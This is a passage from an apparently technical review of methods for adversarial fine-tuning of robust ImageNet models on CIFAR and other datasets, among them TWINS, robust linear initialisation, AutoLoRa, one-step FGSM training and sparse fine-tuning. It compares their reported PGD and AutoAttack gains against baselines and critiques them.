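TWINS tries to preserve the source information held in the batch normalisation layers. Such a layer converts a signal $h$ to $(h-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's mean and standard deviation. During training these come from the current batch, so fine-tuning normally replaces the ImageNet values with CIFAR ones. TWINS uses two copies of the network that share all their weights. One copy, called frozen, normalises with the means and standard deviations saved from ImageNet, and the other, called adaptive, uses those of the current batch.

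Suppose a signal has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on ImageNet, but mean 5 and standard deviation 3 in a batch of CIFAR images. The adaptive copy uses the CIFAR statistics and normalizes a value of 8 to 1, while the frozen copy uses the ImageNet statistics and normalizes it to 6. The shared weights have to give good answers in both cases, which discourages solutions that work only with the new statistics.

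Each training step has three parts:

1. Attack a batch of $B$ target images with ten PGD steps, computed on the adaptive copy.
2. Send half of the attacked images through each copy.
3. Update the shared weights to lower the combined loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B/2}L(\theta_a,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i=B/2+1}^{B}L(\theta_f,x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

Here $\theta_a$ is the adaptive copy, $\theta_f$ the frozen one, and $\lambda$ a constant (1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for CIFAR-100). Splitting the batch keeps training time almost unchanged. After training, only the adaptive copy classifies images.

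The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255, at the best epoch and at the end of training.

| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, final | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 51.84 | 49.41 | 31.38 | 28.52 |
| TWINS | 53.23 | 52.40 | 31.60 | 31.08 |

At the end of training, TWINS is 3.0 points ahead of plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points ahead on CIFAR-100. At the best epoch, its lead is only 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. This suggests that on CIFAR-100 TWINS helps mostly by preventing robust overfitting, and that stopping plain fine-tuning at its best epoch would have worked almost as well.

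#### What the frozen statistics contribute

To test whether the ImageNet statistics matter, Liu and colleagues replaced every frozen mean with 0 and every standard deviation with 1. Both clean and robust accuracy fell. They conclude that the statistics carry robustness from the source, but the test is harsh because the source weights were trained on normalised signals and these values remove the normalisation entirely.

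A fairer test is their "warm-up" version, in which the frozen copy's statistics adjust to attacked target images for one epoch and then stay fixed. Compared with keeping the ImageNet statistics, this lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, and raised clean accuracy by 0.7 and 1.4 points. Keeping the ImageNet statistics may therefore add about a point of robustness, which is no more than the usual difference between two runs.

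Even with the meaningless statistics, TWINS beat plain fine-tuning on some datasets, including CIFAR-100, so part of its benefit must come from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues trace it to the size of the gradients. Doubling a weight vector $w$ doubles the signal, its mean and its deviation, so ordinary batch normalisation cancels the change. The loss depends only on the direction $u=w/\|w\|$, and

$$\|\nabla_w L\|=\frac{\|\nabla_u L\|}{\|w\|}.$$

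When batch normalization uses statistics from the current batch, training can get larger gradients simply by shrinking the weights, which also makes the gradients noisier. Using fixed statistics prevents this. In the TWINS paper's measurements, TWINS had much larger gradients than plain fine-tuning, without more relative variation. The paper argues that these steadier gradients reduce robust overfitting.

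As a result, TWINS moved the weights away from the source model faster than plain fine-tuning did. This is odd for a method meant to preserve the source, and it suggests that distance from the source weights is a poor measure of how much robustness is lost on the target. Distance may matter more for performance on other datasets. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that adversarial fine-tuning moves CLIP further from its original weights than standard fine-tuning does, and attributes CLIP's poorer generalisation to this.

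### Why a feature penalty stops helping

Before designing TWINS, Liu and colleagues tried two more direct ways to preserve robustness. The first was learning without forgetting, which used Shafahi and colleagues' feature penalty but computed it on attacked images instead of clean ones. The second was joint training, in which the network learns the target dataset while continuing to train on attacked ImageNet images with a separate final layer.

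Neither method improved clean or robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech-256, both raised clean accuracy slightly and lowered robust accuracy. In principle, the penalty should have worked better than the version for clean images, because it compares the new features with the source model's on the attacked images.

In standard fine-tuning, the model can stay robust only by keeping the source features. Shafahi and colleagues' penalty preserved about 18% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was all the source features could provide. Adversarial fine-tuning trains for robustness directly and can go far beyond that level, but a penalty that ties the features to the source limits this gain.

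Liu and colleagues also tested the unchanged ImageNet features on CIFAR-10 by freezing all the weights except the final layer's, while letting the normalisation statistics adapt. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 was 12.46% after training on attacked CIFAR-10 images and 0.67% after training on clean ones, compared with about 50% after plain adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network. The penalty therefore pulled the network towards features that were much worse for CIFAR-10.

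They also think the penalty was too strong, although they tried multiplying it by constants from 0.00001 to 0.1 and only 0.0001 worked best for CIFAR-10. A weaker penalty would have been almost the same as no penalty. A feature penalty could still help when target images are scarce or the source features already suit the target, but the drop on Caltech-256 is not encouraging.

### Robust linear initialisation

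Hua and colleagues address the damage at the start of training instead. Their method, robust linear initialisation, has two stages:

1. Freeze the robust source model and train a new final layer on attacked target images.
2. Starting from that layer, continue adversarial training with the whole network, or with a small set of added weights such as LoRA.

This is the adversarial counterpart of the two-stage method that Nern and colleagues tested on clean images.

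The next table shows the results for full fine-tuning of a Swin transformer, with robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255.

| Starting point for the final layer | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 93.02 | 59.12 | 74.36 | 35.62 |
| Linear probing on clean images | 93.34 | 59.34 | – | – |
| Linear probing on attacked images | 94.18 | 60.85 | 76.25 | 37.38 |

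Robust accuracy rose by about 1.7 points on both datasets, and clean accuracy also rose. A first stage on clean images gave almost none of the robustness gain, but with LoRA the same stage gave 1.3 of the 1.7 points, so attacked images aren't always essential in this stage.

Hua and colleagues report larger average gains of 3.88 points in clean accuracy and 2.44 in robust accuracy over five datasets and four ways of fine-tuning. Stanford Dogs raises these averages considerably. There, the method increased the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning from 24.79% to 45.57%, but adversarial linear probing alone had already reached 45.45%, so freezing the features works about as well on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, linear probing alone reached only 37.30%, so the gain must come from combining the two stages.

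The method's main drawback is that it needs a second round of adversarial training. Zhao and Bagchi, who also used a Swin transformer, report that PGD training on CIFAR-10 took 12.2 hours for the final layer and 13.8 hours for the whole network. Doing both would take 26 hours, nearly twice as long as training the whole network alone.

### AutoLoRa

Many forms of adversarial fine-tuning, including TRADES, train on both clean and attacked images. In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) found that the clean and adversarial parts of the loss give the feature extractor gradients that point in very different directions, with a cosine similarity close to zero. Such updates can partly undo each other, which would make training unstable and sensitive to its settings.

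They therefore give the clean images some weights of their own. A low-rank branch, the same kind of compact correction that LoRA uses, adds a matrix $BA$ to the extractor's weights $\theta_1$. Clean images pass through $\theta_1+BA$ and attacked images through $\theta_1$ alone. With $f$ for the model's output and $f_{BA}$ for its output with the branch, the loss is

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{BA}(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda_1)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta),f_{BA}(x)\big).$$

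CE is the cross-entropy loss, and KL measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities. The clean term updates the branch and the final layer but not the extractor. The extractor still learns from clean images indirectly, because the last term pulls its predictions for attacked images towards the branch's predictions for clean ones. The branch adds less than 5% to the number of weights, and the finished model doesn't use it.

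The "auto" in the name refers to the automatic adjustment of $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and the learning rate. If $a$ is the branch's accuracy on clean training images, then $\lambda_1=1-a$ and $\lambda_2=6a$. At 40% accuracy these are 0.6 and 2.4, and at 90% they are 0.1 and 5.4. Training thus starts with the clean task and shifts towards robustness as the branch becomes a better teacher. The learning rate halves when robust accuracy on held-out images stops improving, a rule that Xu and colleagues adapted from how AutoAttack chooses step sizes.

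With a robust ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, AutoLoRa raised robust accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.51% to 57.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.25% to 35.25% on CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-18, the gains were 1.3 and 2.6 points. Adding the automatic learning rate to TWINS barely changed its robust accuracy on either dataset, so the gains probably come from the other parts of AutoLoRa. The automatic rate is still convenient, because TWINS needed a search over several settings for each dataset.

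### One-step attacks

Training on one-step FGSM images makes adversarial fine-tuning faster but does not improve its result. For Zhao and Bagchi's Swin transformer, it took a quarter of the time of PGD and lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by an average of 1.4 points. When a model is trained from scratch, one-step FGSM often leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model loses nearly all resistance to PGD.

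This collapse happens because FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the clean image, and then moves by the full budget. This step finds a harmful change only if the loss keeps rising along the way. Suppose that, for one image, the loss rises from 0.2 to 3 halfway through the budget and falls back to 0.1 at the end. FGSM steps past the peak and ends at a low-loss image, while PGD's smaller steps stop near the peak. A network trained only on FGSM images can lower its loss by creating such peaks without becoming more robust, so its accuracy is high under FGSM but low under PGD.

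Catastrophic overfitting is a different problem from robust overfitting, which also affects PGD training and leaves the network with most of its robustness.

A source model trained with PGD probably starts with few such peaks, so FGSM attacks it almost as well as PGD does. When Zhao and Bagchi raised the budget on Caltech256, full fine-tuning began to collapse at 12/255, adapters at 16/255 and bias tuning at 24/255, while linear probing never did. The usual remedies for collapse did not help at 8/255. A random starting point slightly lowered robust accuracy, and a penalty that keeps the gradient's direction steady within the budget made no difference on average but made training take 51% longer. Earlier studies had found that these remedies added more than 7 and 10 points, respectively, when models were trained from scratch.

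Using FGSM as a shortcut reduces robustness more on the CIFAR datasets than on average. Across four ways of fine-tuning a Swin transformer at 8/255, it lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100, but raised clean accuracy by about 1.5 points on each. These scores come from the best epoch of each run, so they don't show whether FGSM worsens robust overfitting late in training.

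One-step attacks also make robust linear initialisation faster. On Stanford Dogs at 8/255, using FGSM in both stages took 3 hours and gave 35.34% robust accuracy, compared with 12.5 hours and 36.56% for PGD in both. Using FGSM for the final layer and then PGD for the whole network gave the highest robust accuracy, 37.35%, in 7.8 hours.

### Which gains hold under AutoAttack

All the scores below are robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255, starting from robust ImageNet models. "Plain" means adversarial fine-tuning without the added method.

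| Method and network | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, with method | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWINS, ResNet-50 | 48.46 | 49.81 | 23.47 | 26.73 |
| TWINS, ResNet-50, average of three runs | 47.56 | 48.99 | 24.93 | 26.06 |
| TWINS with TRADES loss, ResNet-50 | 50.31 | 51.71 | 26.40 | 28.29 |
| TWINS, ResNet-50, rerun by Xu and colleagues | 51.67 | 51.73 | 28.26 | 28.37 |
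| AutoLoRa, ResNet-50 | 51.67 | 52.00 | 28.26 | 29.50 |
| AutoLoRa, ResNet-18 | 47.52 | 48.95 | 24.07 | 27.48 |
| Robust linear initialisation, Swin | 54.9 | 56.3 | 31.8 | 32.7 |

Every method keeps some of its advantage, so none of them merely exploits weaknesses in PGD. But the gains depend heavily on which plain model they are measured against, especially for TWINS.

TWINS's largest gain, 3.26 points on CIFAR-100, is over an unusually weak plain fine-tuning baseline. When Liu and colleagues varied the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, plain fine-tuning scored between 23.47% and 27.16%, and the main comparison used the setting with the lowest score. With the best setting for each method, TWINS leads by only 0.65 points. Over three runs, its average lead was 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100, but individual runs varied by about a point, so neither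 lead is secure.

The rerun by Xu and colleagues is more damaging to the case for TWINS. Their TWINS scores nearly match the original scores with the TRADES loss, but their plain model, which also used TRADES, did 1.4 and 1.9 points better than in the original work. That left TWINS about 0.1 points ahead, most likely because they kept the best epoch of every run, which removes the harm from robust overfitting. On ResNet-50, then, early stopping gives most of the benefit of TWINS. With ResNet-18, TWINS still led by 1.4 points on CIFAR-100.

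The evidence for AutoLoRa is better, because Xu and colleagues ran every method three times and found its AutoAttack gains on both CIFAR datasets statistically significant. But the gain on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 is a third of a point, which is too small to matter in practice. The gains on CIFAR-100 are more useful. Xu and colleagues chose the best epoch by its score on test images, so all the methods' scores are slightly too high.

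Robust linear initialisation kept 1.4 points of its 1.7-point gain on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 of its 1.8-point gain on CIFAR-100. It was less reliable when only part of the network could change. With LoRA it added about a point on both datasets, but with bias tuning it added 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and lost 1.2 on CIFAR-100. Hua and colleagues say it sets a new record, beating TWINS and AutoLoRa, but those methods used a ResNet-50. The plain Swin transformer already beats both by more than two points, so the comparison mostly reflects the difference between networks.

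The source model's training can matter as much as the fine-tuning method. When Liu and colleagues used an ImageNet source trained at a perturbation budget of 8/255 instead of 4/255, plain fine-tuning reached 27.71% on CIFAR-100, a point more than TWINS reached from the 4/255 source. TWINS reached 28.62% from the 8/255 source. A user who can download a source trained at the intended budget gets this improvement without extra work.

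Zhao and Bagchi did not run AutoAttack on their CIFAR models, so the cost of one-step training on CIFAR is known only under PGD.

### Newer methods that train fewer weights

Recent work has tried to match the robustness of full adversarial fine-tuning while changing only a small part of the network. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (2024) generates separate LoRA modules for several kinds of adversarial training, so that each can benefit from the others. On CIFAR-10, its module for plain adversarial training beat full fine-tuning of a ViT by 1.9 points under PGD-20, but by only 0.6 under AutoAttack.

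*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) selects individual weights to fine-tune instead of adding modules. The method runs adversarial training for one epoch, records the average size of each weight's gradient, and then fine-tunes only the 5% with the largest gradients. In a ViT on CIFAR-10, the top 5% accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. Setting these weights to zero in a finished robust model cut its PGD-20 accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% reduced it to 39.48%.

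Under AutoAttack, the sparse method reached 41.61% on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.16% for full fine-tuning and 38.63% for LoRA. On CIFAR-100 it reached 21.80%, slightly below the 22.58% of full fine-tuning. With a Swin transformer on CIFAR-10, it was 2.7 points behind. The method saves memory but not time, because each step still computes all the gradients.

Wang and colleagues showed that changing only 5% of the weights can make an ordinary ImageNet model robust. All their source models started with 0% robust accuracy, so their results don't show whether leaving the other 95% untouched would preserve the robustness of a robust source. Such a source might need changes to different weights. The best selection shifts even within one run. When they repeated the selection at epoch 10, only about 56% of the originally selected weights were still in the top 5%.
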